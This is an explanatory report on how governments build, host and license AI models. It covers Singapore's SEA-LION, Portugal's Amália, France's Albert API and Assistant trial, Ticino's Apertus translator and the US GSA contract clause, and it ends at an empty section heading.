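SEA-LION began in 2023 as part of a S$70 million (US$52 million) government initiative. AI Singapore, the national programme that runs it, trained two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It rented 256 Nvidia chips from Amazon, and training the larger model took 26 days. This used about 160,000 GPU-hours, a small fraction of what Apertus needed.

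AI Singapore had several reasons to train SEA-LION from scratch besides the restrictive licence on Meta's first Llama model. Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained* reports that the team wanted a model people could use without copyright risk, so it trained only on text free of copyright. This ruled out Llama 2, because Meta had not disclosed the sources of its training data. The team also wanted more regional text, and Southeast Asian languages made up 13% of SEA-LION's data, compared with 0.5% of Llama 2's.

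Leslie Teo, who directs AI products at AI Singapore, explained the later switch to open models in a talk summarised in SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025). Teo said that training from scratch had shown that local data makes a difference, and that the team could then get the same benefit more cheaply by continuing to train the best open models. Teo now wants smaller models that run on an ordinary laptop.

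Teo also said that the new method reduces "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old skills when a model trains on new data. This is a puzzling reason for the change, because a model trained from scratch has no old skills to lose. The claim makes more sense if it means that the team found a way to add regional languages without damaging the underlying model. For the third version, the team trained Google's Gemma 2 on 200 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*.

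The change brought back the problem the first version had avoided. Google, Meta and Alibaba do not disclose the full training data of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, so AI Singapore cannot promise that a model built on them is free of copyrighted text. This helps explain why it has also built a version on Apertus. Teo told Ibrahim that knowing exactly what data went into a model matters for research, and that Apertus is one of the few models that make this possible. Teo accepts that a developer who must disclose everything cannot use some of the best data.

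Sources disagree about how open SEA-LION is. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on training models for the region, states that no Southeast Asian model discloses its training data. But AI Singapore promised in *SEA-LION* (2025) to release the dataset behind the model's third version, and it told GovInsider, for *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, that it posts its datasets on Hugging Face. Even if AI Singapore publishes every text it added, only the version built on Apertus can be fully open, because the data behind the other base models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, is secret.

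AI Singapore offers the model to companies, non-profits and governments across the region. The first pilot users included the IT company NCS and the Indonesian online marketplace Tokopedia. Migrant workers in Thailand have used it in legal disputes for help with translation and cultural context. These examples do not show that Singapore's own ministries rely on the model.

### Portugal's Amália

Portugal released Amália on July 1, 2026, a 9-billion-parameter model for European Portuguese, which commercial models often confuse with the much more common Brazilian variety. Portugal's EU-backed recovery plan paid the initial €5.5 million, as The Next Web reports in *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model*. About 60 researchers at public universities and research centres worked on the model.

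The Amália team started from EuroLLM-9B, a European model trained on public supercomputers, and trained it further on text from Arquivo.pt, an archive of Portuguese web pages. It then trained the model to follow instructions, which took 88 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 5,600 GPU-hours. All of the team's training ran on public supercomputers in Spain and Portugal. Amália follows the same method as the later SEA-LION models, but it does not depend on a model from a large technology company. The consortium has published the model's weights and its instruction-training datasets, according to the AMALIA model card.

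The intended users are public bodies, companies and universities, and the government has moved towards using the model itself within months:

- In October 2025 an early version became available on IAedu, a public platform for education and research, as NOVA FCT (2025) announced.
- In July 2026 the government was still exploring an assistant for its gov.pt portal, according to *AMALIA* (2026), a page on its digital services site.
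- In September a minister announced plans to bring a prototype to public service counters, as reported in *Governo quer AMÁLIA a apoiar respostas no atendimento de serviços públicos* (Caçador, 2026).
- In November another minister, Gonçalo Matias, said that education, justice and defence were already using the model, according to *Gonçalo Matias* (Andrade, 2026).

Amália's use in education is well documented. The evidence for its use in justice and defence is a statement by the minister in charge of state reform, who has an interest in showing progress. It matters whether these two fields are testing the model or using it routinely, because its developers advise against using it for serious decisions without a qualified person to check them.

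Amália also shows that download counts are a poor measure of government use. The page for one version recorded only 837 downloads in a month, but one download could supply a whole ministry.

### OpenEuroLLM, Soofi S and Latam-GPT

The European consortium OpenEuroLLM has released its first large model, Prelude 9B, which has 9 billion parameters. The consortium trained it on 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 chips of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. The project's budget was €37.4 million in early 2025, partly from the EU, according to Inside IT's *Europa lanciert erstes KI-Sprachmodell* (2026). The consortium published the weights, code, training data, logs and test results under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Prelude is as open as Apertus.

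Prelude is also a much smaller project than Apertus. The large version of Apertus took about twelve times as much computation to train, estimated by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens. Despite Prelude's European purpose, about 80% of its data is English text, mathematics and code, and other languages make up the remaining 20%.

Prelude is a base model that has not been trained to follow instructions or tested for safety, so no ministry could offer it to citizens in its present form. The consortium intends it for researchers and as a basis for later models, and plans a new version within weeks. OpenEuroLLM also posted intermediate copies during training so researchers could study how the model's abilities developed.

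Germany's Soofi S comes from a programme called Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models, in which research institutes work with start-ups. The federal economics ministry supports the programme with about €20 million. It set out to build an open model of around 100 billion parameters, mainly for European industry. The programme rents computing power from Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich, whereas the Swiss team used a machine owned by a public university.

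Latam-GPT has less money and covers a wider territory. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates the work with institutions across Latin America and presented the model in February 2026. The regional development bank CAF is one of its main funders. The team retrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on texts from the region. It hopes that governments, schools and companies will build services on it. As with the Llama-based versions of SEA-LION, outsiders cannot examine Meta's original training data.

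### Who decides between releases?

Researchers run Apertus. Sanders and Schneier, who interviewed Schlag, report that the scientists keep the project apart from Swiss political institutions because they do not want to answer to political demands or give up decisions about their own work. The ETH Board supervises the universities, but citizens have less influence over Apertus than over a public water or electricity company.

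This independence means a government cannot easily order the team to make the model favor its policies, which matters to a parliament or an election office. But it also means nobody outside the project has to approve changes to the charter or the training data. The team has said it will open the charter to wider participation, but for now the public can mainly send feedback, request deletions or join events such as Hack Apertus, a series of open programming sessions that runs until May 2027. Supporters have founded a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, to work with the researchers. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that maintaining a public model involves many tasks that don't advance an academic career.

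Portugal's government is more directly involved in its model. The national science foundation coordinates the research, and a state agency for technological reform coordinates the model's use in public administration. In September 2026 a cabinet resolution provided another €1.8 million for a second phase, which includes AI tools for government offices, according to Tek Notícias' *AMÁLIA avança para a próxima fase de desenvolvimento com agentes de IA* (2026). Voters can therefore hold somebody responsible for the project's direction, but the same cabinet will use the model and decide whether to keep paying for it. The consortium leaves all responsibility for an application's output to whoever builds it, so if an assistant on gov.pt gives a citizen wrong advice, the agency that runs the assistant has to answer for it.

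Outside linguists and native speakers contribute texts to AI Singapore and check whether its models' answers suit their language and culture. They have more influence over the data than the Swiss survey respondents had over the charter, but AI Singapore chooses whom to involve and what to do with their advice. AI Singapore itself has little influence over the companies whose models it adapts.

OpenEuroLLM lists community involvement among its aims in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*. Outsiders can follow its training runs on a public progress page and study the data mix language by language, but the consortium decided to give four fifths of that mix to English, mathematics and code.

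## How do governments run open-weight models themselves?

An open-weight model is a set of files, so an agency that wants to offer one to its staff needs chips, software to run it, a way to control who uses it, and people to maintain the system. Self-hosting means running the model on machines that the agency owns or controls, so the model's developer never sees the requests.

Albert API, run by the French state's digital directorate, DINUM, is a well-documented example. It lets other public bodies build AI into their own software without each setting up a model. According to DINUM's *Albert API*, more than 70 public projects use the service and it handles over 100,000 requests a week. That averages about 200 requests a day per project, so many of the projects are probably small or still in testing.

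### From the model to the user

A service of this kind needs several models. DINUM's *Modèles disponibles* lists gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the American company OpenAI, as the main general-purpose model. DINUM also offers Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral, for simple jobs such as sorting or correcting text, and specialised models for searching documents and reading scanned pages. A French state service therefore relies on an American model for much of its harder work, but OpenAI can neither read the requests nor take back the model's files.

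Inference servers hold a model's weights in memory and calculate its answers. Mistral Medium 3.5, which DINUM offers only to partner ministries that request it, has 128 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 256 gigabytes, but a standard Nvidia H100 chip holds only 80, so the software must compress the model or split it across several chips. vLLM, a common program for this work, also processes many users' requests together to keep the chips busy. CSIESR (2026), an association of university IT services, presented a plan for French universities in which a dispatcher passes requests to Mistral Medium and other models on groups of two to four chips.

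The gateway is the program between the applications and the servers. Albert API uses OpenGateLLM, which the French government developed and published as open source. When an application sends a request, the gateway checks the application's key and quota, finds a server running the right model and returns the answer. It accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a developer can move an application from OpenAI to Albert API with few changes.

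OpenGateLLM can route requests for one model name to several servers, which spreads the load. The example in its *Routing* documentation connects a single name to both a commercial model on OpenAI's servers and a Llama model on a vLLM server. The documentation strongly recommends using the same model on every server behind a name, because otherwise two identical requests could get answers from different models. The example also shows that an open-source gateway does not by itself keep data inside the government. DINUM's *Introduction* promises that Albert API sends no user data over the internet, but this depends on how DINUM configures the gateway.

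DINUM also gives its models general names, such as "openweight-large". An application that requests this name gets whichever model DINUM currently assigns to it, so nobody has to rewrite the application after an upgrade. But this makes old answers harder to reproduce. For example, an application that requests "mistral-medium-2508", an older version, now gets Mistral Medium 3.5. An institution that hosts its own models can keep an old version for its records, but it has to decide to do so and pay for the storage.

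The gateway's logs are limited too. It records each account's usage, and its settings include fields for the cost of tokens and the carbon footprint of each model, but DINUM promises to keep no trace of the conversations. This protects citizens' data, but an auditor could learn from the gateway only how much a benefits office had used a model, not what it had asked. An agency that may have to explain its decisions must store the requests and answers in its own application.

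Document retrieval uses two of the specialised models, one to index passages and the other to rank them by how well they fit the question. DINUM's *Guides pratiques* explains that the Assistant, the state's chatbot for its staff, sends a short file to the model whole but indexes a long one and sends only selected passages. An official who asks what a 300-page report leaves out may get a poor answer, because the model has not received the whole report. The Assistant searches the web through Brave Search, an American service, so the search terms presumably leave the state's systems.

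The last parts are the user interface and access control. Most officials see only the Assistant's chat window. According to DINUM's *Création de compte & accès*, developers who want to use Albert API directly fill in a form, wait for an administrator's approval and then create keys. They must keep each key on their own server because anyone could copy it from a web page, according to DINUM's *FAQ*. Quotas prevent one project from using all the capacity. A project in limited production can send gpt-oss-120b 5,000 requests a day, which is enough for a specialist tool but not for a chatbot with tens of thousands of daily users.

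Albert API runs in the cloud of Outscale, a French company certified under SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's standard for secure cloud providers. DINUM plans to add Nubo, a state-run cloud. For now, the state chooses the models and controls the software but rents the machines from a private company.

### The Assistant trial

DINUM tested the Assistant with 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026. *L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* (Carbon, 2026) lists the ministries involved as justice, finance, education, culture, and higher education and research, along with the prime minister's services.

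The trial may not have tested an open-weight model. Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), the agreement between the finance ministry and DINUM, describes a partnership with Mistral to test the company's "proprietary" models. The Assistant was to use the commercial model Mistral Medium 3, or a later version, on dedicated machines at Outscale. This is closer to a dedicated private instance than to an agency downloading a model and running it alone, so the results are better evidence about a chatbot that the state runs for its staff than about open weights.

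The French directorate for public-sector reform, DITP, evaluated the trial with DINUM, the finance and justice ministries and researchers from three laboratories. DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) combines three kinds of evidence, all from those two ministries:

- Questionnaires went to testers several times. At the finance ministry, 1,359 people answered in December 2025, 874 in March and 465 in June. At the justice ministry, 700 answered in January. Another 221 finance staff explained in May why they had not tried the tool.
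- Researchers interviewed 19 testers with different jobs, grades and ages.
- Three focus groups with 33 volunteers included a timed experiment.

In the experiment, some participants summarised a six-page document with the Assistant and answered a chain of emails without it, and the others did the reverse. Two independent markers then graded the work out of 20 against a fixed list of criteria.

| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Mark without AI | Mark with AI |
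|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering emails | 21 min | 19 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summarising a document | 33 min | 28 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

The Assistant cut the average time spent on the emails by 2.5 minutes (about 12%) and on the summary by 5.4 minutes (about 16%). The work was also slightly better. These gains are modest, and the experiment was very small. For each task, DITP compared one group of people with a different group of roughly 16, so a few fast writers in either group could have produced much of the gap. DITP warns against applying the results to the whole civil service.

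The questionnaire results were more favourable. Among the testers who answered, 75% found the Assistant useful for their job and 65% would recommend it to a colleague. Two thirds said it saved them time. Of those, 4% estimated the saving at several hours a day, and the rest were almost evenly divided between several hours a week and less than one hour a week. One manager said it generally saved managers no time because they had to check everything.

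People used the Assistant mostly to produce something, such as a draft, summary or table (71% of uses), and less often to ask for information or advice (28%). At the finance ministry, half of the respondents used it at least once a week, and another 41% seem to have used it at least once a month. According to DINUM's *L'Assistant*, the 10,000 users uploaded more than 150,000 documents and sent more than half a million messages in six months, or about two messages per licence each week. A small group of regular users may account for much of the traffic, and some licence holders probably hardly used it.

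The respondents were not typical of French public employees. About 86% belonged to category A, the highest of the three civil service grades, and 35% were managers. Only a fifth were beginners with generative AI. The number of finance respondents fell by two thirds between December and June, and people who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer the later questionnaires. A clerk at a benefits counter might get much less from the tool than these figures suggest.

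The obstacle testers named most often was a lack of trust in the answers, followed by not knowing which functions suited their work. In the June questionnaire, 76% mentioned errors as a risk, 60% leaks of sensitive data and 46% the loss of knowledge or skills. DITP also lists 13 "debts", or costs that appear only after the first productivity gains, such as the extra work of checking the output, dependence on a supplier, and a gradual loss of judgement among staff who let the model do their reasoning. The evaluation does not measure these costs, so its figures on time saved may overstate the long-term benefit.

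### Extension to a million employees

On June 16, 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that all state employees would get a common "sovereign" AI assistant. Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026) reports that the government wanted to avoid depending on foreign tools and to protect the state's data. Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026) puts the number of employees at about one million, a hundred times as many as in the trial. Imperatrice's *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026) reports that the government also barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools.

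The trial was supposed to guide purchases from the middle of 2026. But DITP sent its last questionnaire in June, the month of the launch, so the government almost certainly decided before it had the full results.

Imperatrice describes the model behind the extended service as French. The most likely candidate is Mistral Medium 3.5, because DINUM's catalogue offers it to ministries as the successor to the earlier Medium version. Its weights can be downloaded under a modified MIT licence. If the Assistant uses it, the service has moved from a model the government called proprietary to one the state could keep running without Mistral's help.

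Antoine Valentin, a member of the National Assembly, asked the government where the Assistant would run, whether the site had SecNumCloud certification, and whether a tool on non-sovereign machines could be called sovereign. The trial ran on SecNumCloud-certified machines at Outscale. According to The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*, the government uses "sovereign" to mean built and hosted under French control instead of rented from an American provider. A private French host fits that definition, though the state still depends on that company.

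Security approval came late in the trial. DINUM's *Feuille de route* dates the Assistant's approval for legally defined sensitive data to April 2026, about four months after testing began. Some testers told DITP they couldn't use the tool fully because they were not allowed to enter such data. Albert API was further behind. More than 70 projects were already using it while DINUM was still finalising a version approved for internal state data.

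### Does the Assistant serve staff poorly?

Carbon, writing in the free-market journal *Contrepoints*, argues that the state chose a tool poorly suited to its employees' needs. He relies mainly on DITP's finding that 57% thought other generative AI tools met their needs better. Carbon also cites a tester who found ChatGPT's answers fuller and better organised, and predicts that officials will keep using ChatGPT or Google's Gemini if the Assistant does not improve quickly.

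The criticism is partly right, because Carbon presents the 57% as the view of state employees in general when it comes from testers at two ministries. But most of those testers were experienced users, so many had a basis for comparison. Their answer is also compatible with the 75% who found the Assistant useful, because a tool can be useful and still be worse than the one people have at home.

Some of the gap may come from missing functions, which a better model would not supply. DINUM's roadmap scheduled simple downloadable documents for September and October 2026, and spreadsheets, slides and reliable statistical analysis for November and December. Commercial chatbots already had these functions.

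DITP's experiment cannot settle the dispute because it compared using the Assistant with using no AI. The government could learn much more by giving the same tasks to two matched groups, one using the Assistant and the other using a leading commercial chatbot. The tasks could use invented documents so that no real data left the state. The comparison would show how much quality the state gives up in exchange for control.

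Carbon also argues that the state should abolish repetitive paperwork and cut staff instead of automating the work. This argument is about the size of the state and would apply equally to a commercial chatbot.

### Staff who use other tools

Official tools compete with chatbots that employees can open in a browser. DITP's *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (April 2026) reports that 55% of respondents said they used chatbots on their own initiative and outside any official framework, a practice often called shadow AI. A civil servant who pastes a citizen's file into a public chatbot may send personal data to a foreign company without the agency knowing.

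The 55% comes from a questionnaire that DITP put online from January to April 2026 for French civil service staff who had already had contact with AI tools. The 1,867 respondents were not representative of the whole service. About 84% belonged to category A or the senior grade above it, nearly a quarter worked for the education ministry, and 18% worked for the economy ministry. People who already use AI are more likely than their colleagues to try several chatbots, so the share for all staff is probably lower.

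The survey is more informative about why people use unofficial tools. Since 85% of respondents also used tools from their employer, at least 40% must have used both kinds. For them, having an official tool had not been enough to end unofficial use. Respondents most often named the performance and quality of the available tools as an obstacle (47%), followed by a lack of training (44%). Only 31% had received training from their employer. In the foreword to DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026), the minister David Amiel tells staff that those who can use AI will have a considerable advantage in their work, which makes the lack of training harder to justify.

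The Assistant seems to draw some people away from commercial tools. In DITP's evaluation of the trial, 56% of testers said they now used non-sovereign tools less often at work. This is a benefit, but the figure relies on people reporting their own behaviour to their employer, and those who use ChatGPT less often may still use it.

State inspectors reached a similar conclusion about the need for an official tool. In *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, a report from the inspectorates for finance and social affairs, Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026) write that shadow AI, the use of AI tools without permission, could involve up to 40% of public officials. The figure comes from a 2025 study by an organisation of senior local government managers, which found that 40% of local authority staff used AI tools in this way. It is weaker than it looks because the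 inspectors extended it to the state and the health service, where the work and the rules are different.

Their evidence on duplication is stronger. DINUM had identified more than 140 AI products in the state, with some ministries running none and one running 74. Several ministries had separately built general-purpose assistants with similar functions, including GenIAl, MIrAI and PIAG. Cunéo and colleagues blame a lack of coordination and warn of a "graveyard of proof-of-concepts", trials that never become services. In local government, some 90% of cities were involved in AI, but 73% of municipalities with fewer than 3,500 inhabitants had no projects.

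The inspectors also found benefits where a tool had a clear purpose. Staff who answer citizens' comments on the Services Publics + platform used AI to search documents, and the average response time fell from 19 days to three. In Plaisir, near Paris, the share of missed calls fell from 55% to 8% after the town introduced a chatbot. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes may have contributed.

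The first of the report's 13 proposals is to give every public official a secure general-purpose tool. The government did this for state employees two months later, but the proposal also covered local authorities and the health service. Others are to keep a map of AI projects in each administration, share chips and hosting, and write standard contract clauses that let an agency change supplier. Albert API already offers much of the shared infrastructure. Cunéo and colleagues want a multi-year plan to fund and extend such sharing, because otherwise each ministry has a reason to keep building its own.

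### A translation system in Ticino

The Swiss canton of Ticino uses its model only for translation. Its employees translate documents between Italian, German, French and other languages, many of which contain confidential information. They may use online services such as DeepL, but when the rules require it, they must first remove personal details by hand. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes a replacement for these services that runs on chips in the canton's own data centre.

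A local company, Artificialy, built the system on the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus. It fine-tuned the model in stages, first on broad language data, then on increasingly selective sets, and finally on human translations and feedback. In the company's own tests, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 90% before fine-tuning and 94% after. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 92% without fine-tuning, and Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4%.

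The scores suggest that a small model trained for one task can match or beat a larger general one, which matters to an administration that must buy its own chips. But Artificialy was testing its own product, and the differences are only a few points. Feedback from the people who use the translations will be better evidence. In the first phase, about 100 employees who translate every day were to test the tool and report problems. They can compare each translation with the original and so catch many errors before a document leaves the office.

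Artificialy's earlier version of the tool used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computer centre, said the published training data was an important reason for switching to Apertus. He also said the data was free of copyright and released for AI training. That is an overstatement, because a website's owner keeps the copyright even if the site does not block crawlers.

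Ticino has more physical control over its system than the French state has over Albert API, because the canton owns the building and the machines. It still relies on a private company for fine-tuning, and presumably for later improvements.

### Models for parliamentary work

France's tax directorate has fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 to summarise legislative amendments. AgentPublic, a Hugging Face page that collects models French administrations have adapted, lists two versions of the resulting model, LLaMandement. It also lists early Albert chatbots that DINUM made by fine-tuning small Mistral and Llama models.

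LLaMandement belongs to the executive, although it processes parliament's texts. This arrangement is reasonable when a ministry wants to know what hundreds of amendments would do before a debate. But a legislature needs access to a model separate from the executive's, which parliament could get by running its own copy of an open-weight model.

### The work a vendor would otherwise do

An institution that runs its own model has to do tasks that a commercial service would include, or pay a contractor to do them.

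A government that runs an open-weight model itself must keep the system secure. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises designing AI systems securely, managing their vulnerabilities and checking suppliers' software, whether proprietary or open source. Its *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* covers the most common uses in government, including chatbots, document summaries and writing code. An inference server, a gateway and a document database each need updates, and a flaw in one can let an attacker into the others. Anyone can inspect OpenGateLLM's code for flaws, but DINUM still has to install the fixes on its own service.

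The institution must also test how each model behaves. DINUM put DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, on trial from July 26 to October 31, 2026, as a possible replacement for its programming model. It warned users that the model might censor some answers, advised them to use it only for code, and asked them to report whether the limits were acceptable. The warning is sensible and limiting use to code lowers the risk, but user reports are a weak safety test because people notice a wrong answer more easily than an omission. DINUM also says its advice on which model to use comes from users' experience and carries no guarantee. A ministry that wants to use one of these models for decisions about citizens needs to test it on its own cases.

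Upgrades require the same work again. DINUM scheduled a three-month trial of Google's Gemma 4, ending on December 1, 2026, before deciding whether the model should replace the medium-sized one. The trial gives application teams time to compare the two models' answers, and a commercial supplier may not offer that time. But each team still has to repeat its checks, and DINUM's staff have to follow new releases, choose candidates and decide when to remove an old model.

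Finally, somebody has to help when the service fails. DINUM's developer guide lists what to include in a fault report, such as the time, the error code and the model involved. It doesn't yet name a support channel, which a note from DINUM marks as still "to be verified", and it refers developers to their own organisation's procedure. This is an inconvenience for an experiment, but an office that pays benefits through an application built on Albert API would need a named team, a promised response time and a way to keep working while the model is unavailable.

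## What does a government get when it licenses a commercial model?

An agency that licenses a commercial model pays a supplier to do most of the work that DINUM does for Albert API, such as running servers, fixing security flaws and preparing new versions. But the supplier also decides how the model behaves and when to retire it, except where the contract limits those decisions. Such contracts are often confidential, but the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, publishes its main AI prices and a standard contract clause.

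### From one dollar to paying by the token

In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for large organisations, for $1 per agency. That month it also agreed a $1 price with Anthropic for all three branches of government, and it then added Google's Gemini for $0.47. Agencies could try a leading model without finding a budget for it, and their staff could get used to the product before anyone had to pay the regular price. By August 2026 the three deals had about a month left, and FedScoop (2026), a news site on federal technology, found no public plan for what would follow.

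GSA has since moved two of the three suppliers to usage-based pricing. The table shows the prices on GSA's *Buy SI* page in late November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.

| Service | Price | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% discount on tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude Enterprise | 40% discount on tokens | January 2029 |
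| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI's Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity's Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

The OpenAI agreement runs for 27 months from October 1, 2026, with no access fee and no minimum order. The Claude agreement also has no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). GSA calls the OpenAI pricing stable, but the discount is a share of a price that the supplier sets, and GSA's announcement mentions no ceiling. An agency's bill was fixed under the old offer but now grows with use, and GSA advises agencies to set limits and check consumption regularly.

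GSA says its AI deals saved about $1.4 billion and gave some 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. The savings figure probably overstates the benefit. If GSA measured the saving against normal prices, it counted licences that many agencies would never have bought at those prices.

The price also depends on which version of a service an agency needs. Cloud services sold to federal agencies must have, or be seeking, authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud providers. In 2025 the reseller Carahsoft offered Claude in two versions. Claude for Government met the "High" FedRAMP standard and could handle sensitive but unclassified material, such as law enforcement data. Claude for Enterprise connected to office programs like Slack and Microsoft 365, and Carahsoft promised in its guide that Anthropic would not train on customers' data.

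### The federal contract clause

GSA's clause on language models (552.239-7001) took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, which let contracting officers use it before the formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not a contractor's internal use of AI. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service from the supplier, including terms that a user accepts with a click.

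Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, goes through the main duties, and most of them have a significant limit.

| Subject | What the supplier must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a model | Offer the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | The supplier need only make "reasonable efforts" |
| Harmful changes | Report within seven days a material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful | The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, which may already be in use |
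| Testing | Provide tools so that the agency can run its own tests on the system its staff use | The supplier need only make "best efforts" |
| Logs | Provide a summary of recorded steps, the models used, the sources retrieved and access by human reviewers | It covers only what the system does and records |
| End of contract | Permanently delete government data, including backups and fine-tuned weights, and document the deletion | The government can direct otherwise in writing |

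Thirty days is a short time to test a replacement. DINUM gave its application teams three months to compare Gemma 4 with the model it might replace. Suppliers sometimes give more notice, as when Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. OpenAI planned to shut down Evals, its service for testing models, on November 30 as well. An agency that had built its tests on Evals would have had to move them while checking new models.

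The logs are the most useful item for an institution that has to explain its decisions. They could show an auditor which regulations a model retrieved before it drafted a refusal of benefits. But the clause states that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The claimant could learn what the system looked up, but not why it applied one reading of a rule rather than another. If a system cannot produce these summaries when the agency signs the contract, the supplier may add the function later and provide an interim alternative until then.

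The deletion duty protects citizens' data, but deletion can destroy evidence. Suppose an agency has fine-tuned a licensed model and used it to assess claims. If the supplier deletes the tuned weights when the contract ends, nobody can rerun the model for an appeal the following year. The agency can prevent this by giving the supplier a written instruction before the contract ends.

Records of use can be sensitive even when they contain no citizen's file. A sudden rise in questions about one country's banks, for example, could reveal that a finance ministry is preparing sanctions. The clause therefore defines "government usage context" as records created by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or support conclusions about its non-public activities. Companies that provide hosting, maintenance or technical support may access government data only as far as the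 contract requires.

The clause also treats open models differently according to how much their developers publish. A main contractor does not have to pass on rules about foreign control for a fully open model, but does for an open-weight one. Mistral Large 4 would therefore not qualify for the exemption. Apertus might, but the definition requires the training datasets to be publicly available for inspection, and the Swiss team published scripts that rebuild its data. A contracting officer would have to decide whether the scripts are enough.

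Reliability terms are mostly left to individual orders. When GSA announced its agreement with OpenAI, it promised training and help with adoption but gave no minimum uptime or response time for faults. DINUM's support arrangements have the same gap, but an agency buying a service can demand specific figures and a penalty for missing them.

### Courts, legislatures and an Australian contract

*The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles Superior Court formed a partnership with an AI company in March 2026. The company supports case management and helps with case information, summaries, research, analysis and drafting. These tasks carry different risks. A clerk can check a list of hearing dates in a minute, but a judge who starts from a model's analysis may adopt its emphasis on certain facts without noticing. GSA's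 clause applies only to GSA's contracts, so a state court that deals directly with a company has to negotiate its own rights to logs and old model versions.

Congress and the federal courts can order ChatGPT through GSA, but GSA is an executive agency, and it negotiated the terms. The clause gives the rights to test and suspend a model to "the Government". A congressional office should therefore specify in its order that its own staff exercise those rights and that no executive agency can read its logs.

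Australia's agreement with OpenAI shows how little information a parliament may have about such a deal. Lu and colleagues quote its stated purpose as the "provision of AI". A member of parliament who knows no more than that cannot ask ministers a precise question about the terms. Publishing a standard clause, as GSA has done, would at least let members see the minimum that every supplier had accepted, even if individual prices stayed secret.

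### Who sets the model's values?

A commercial model's behaviour comes mostly from its developer. Frazier and Reddie describe how a small number of engineers shape a model's "character" through the choice of training data, the training methods and company rules on forbidden actions. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how they want their models to behave. In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent". OpenAI's Model Spec contains more explicit rules and ranks whose instructions take priority. An agency can add its own instructions, for instance on tone or on which sources to use, but only within the limits of what the developer has already trained into the model.

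Usage policies are a separate limit. They are contract terms that list what a customer may not do with a service, regardless of whether the model would comply. A government can try to negotiate an exception to a usage policy, but changing the contract won't remove a trained refusal, which requires further training or different instructions.

The US government has tried to influence developers' choices through its purchasing. Under Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", agencies must apply two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, when they select models. GSA included these principles in the June 2026 draft of its AI clause, along with a ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticised the draft, and the principles were one of the industry's main complaints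 (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final clause mostly drops that language. A supplier must now make reasonable efforts to have its model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must also have the model acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

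But GSA kept its power to act on test results and widened it in one respect. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed a performance problem. The supplier's duty is therefore fairly mild, but the government can stop using its product because of a test the government designed. An administration could misuse this power against a model that gives accurate but unwelcome answers. Publishing the tests and the reasons for each suspension would make that harder.

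How neutral a model must be is also unclear. Frazier and Reddie cite tests by *The Washington Post* in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. ChatGPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers in the vast majority of cases. The makers of all three models remain on GSA's price list, so the neutrality rules have not worked as a simple cutoff. Newer models have since replaced those the newspaper tested, which also makes it harder to base a rule on such scores.

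### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

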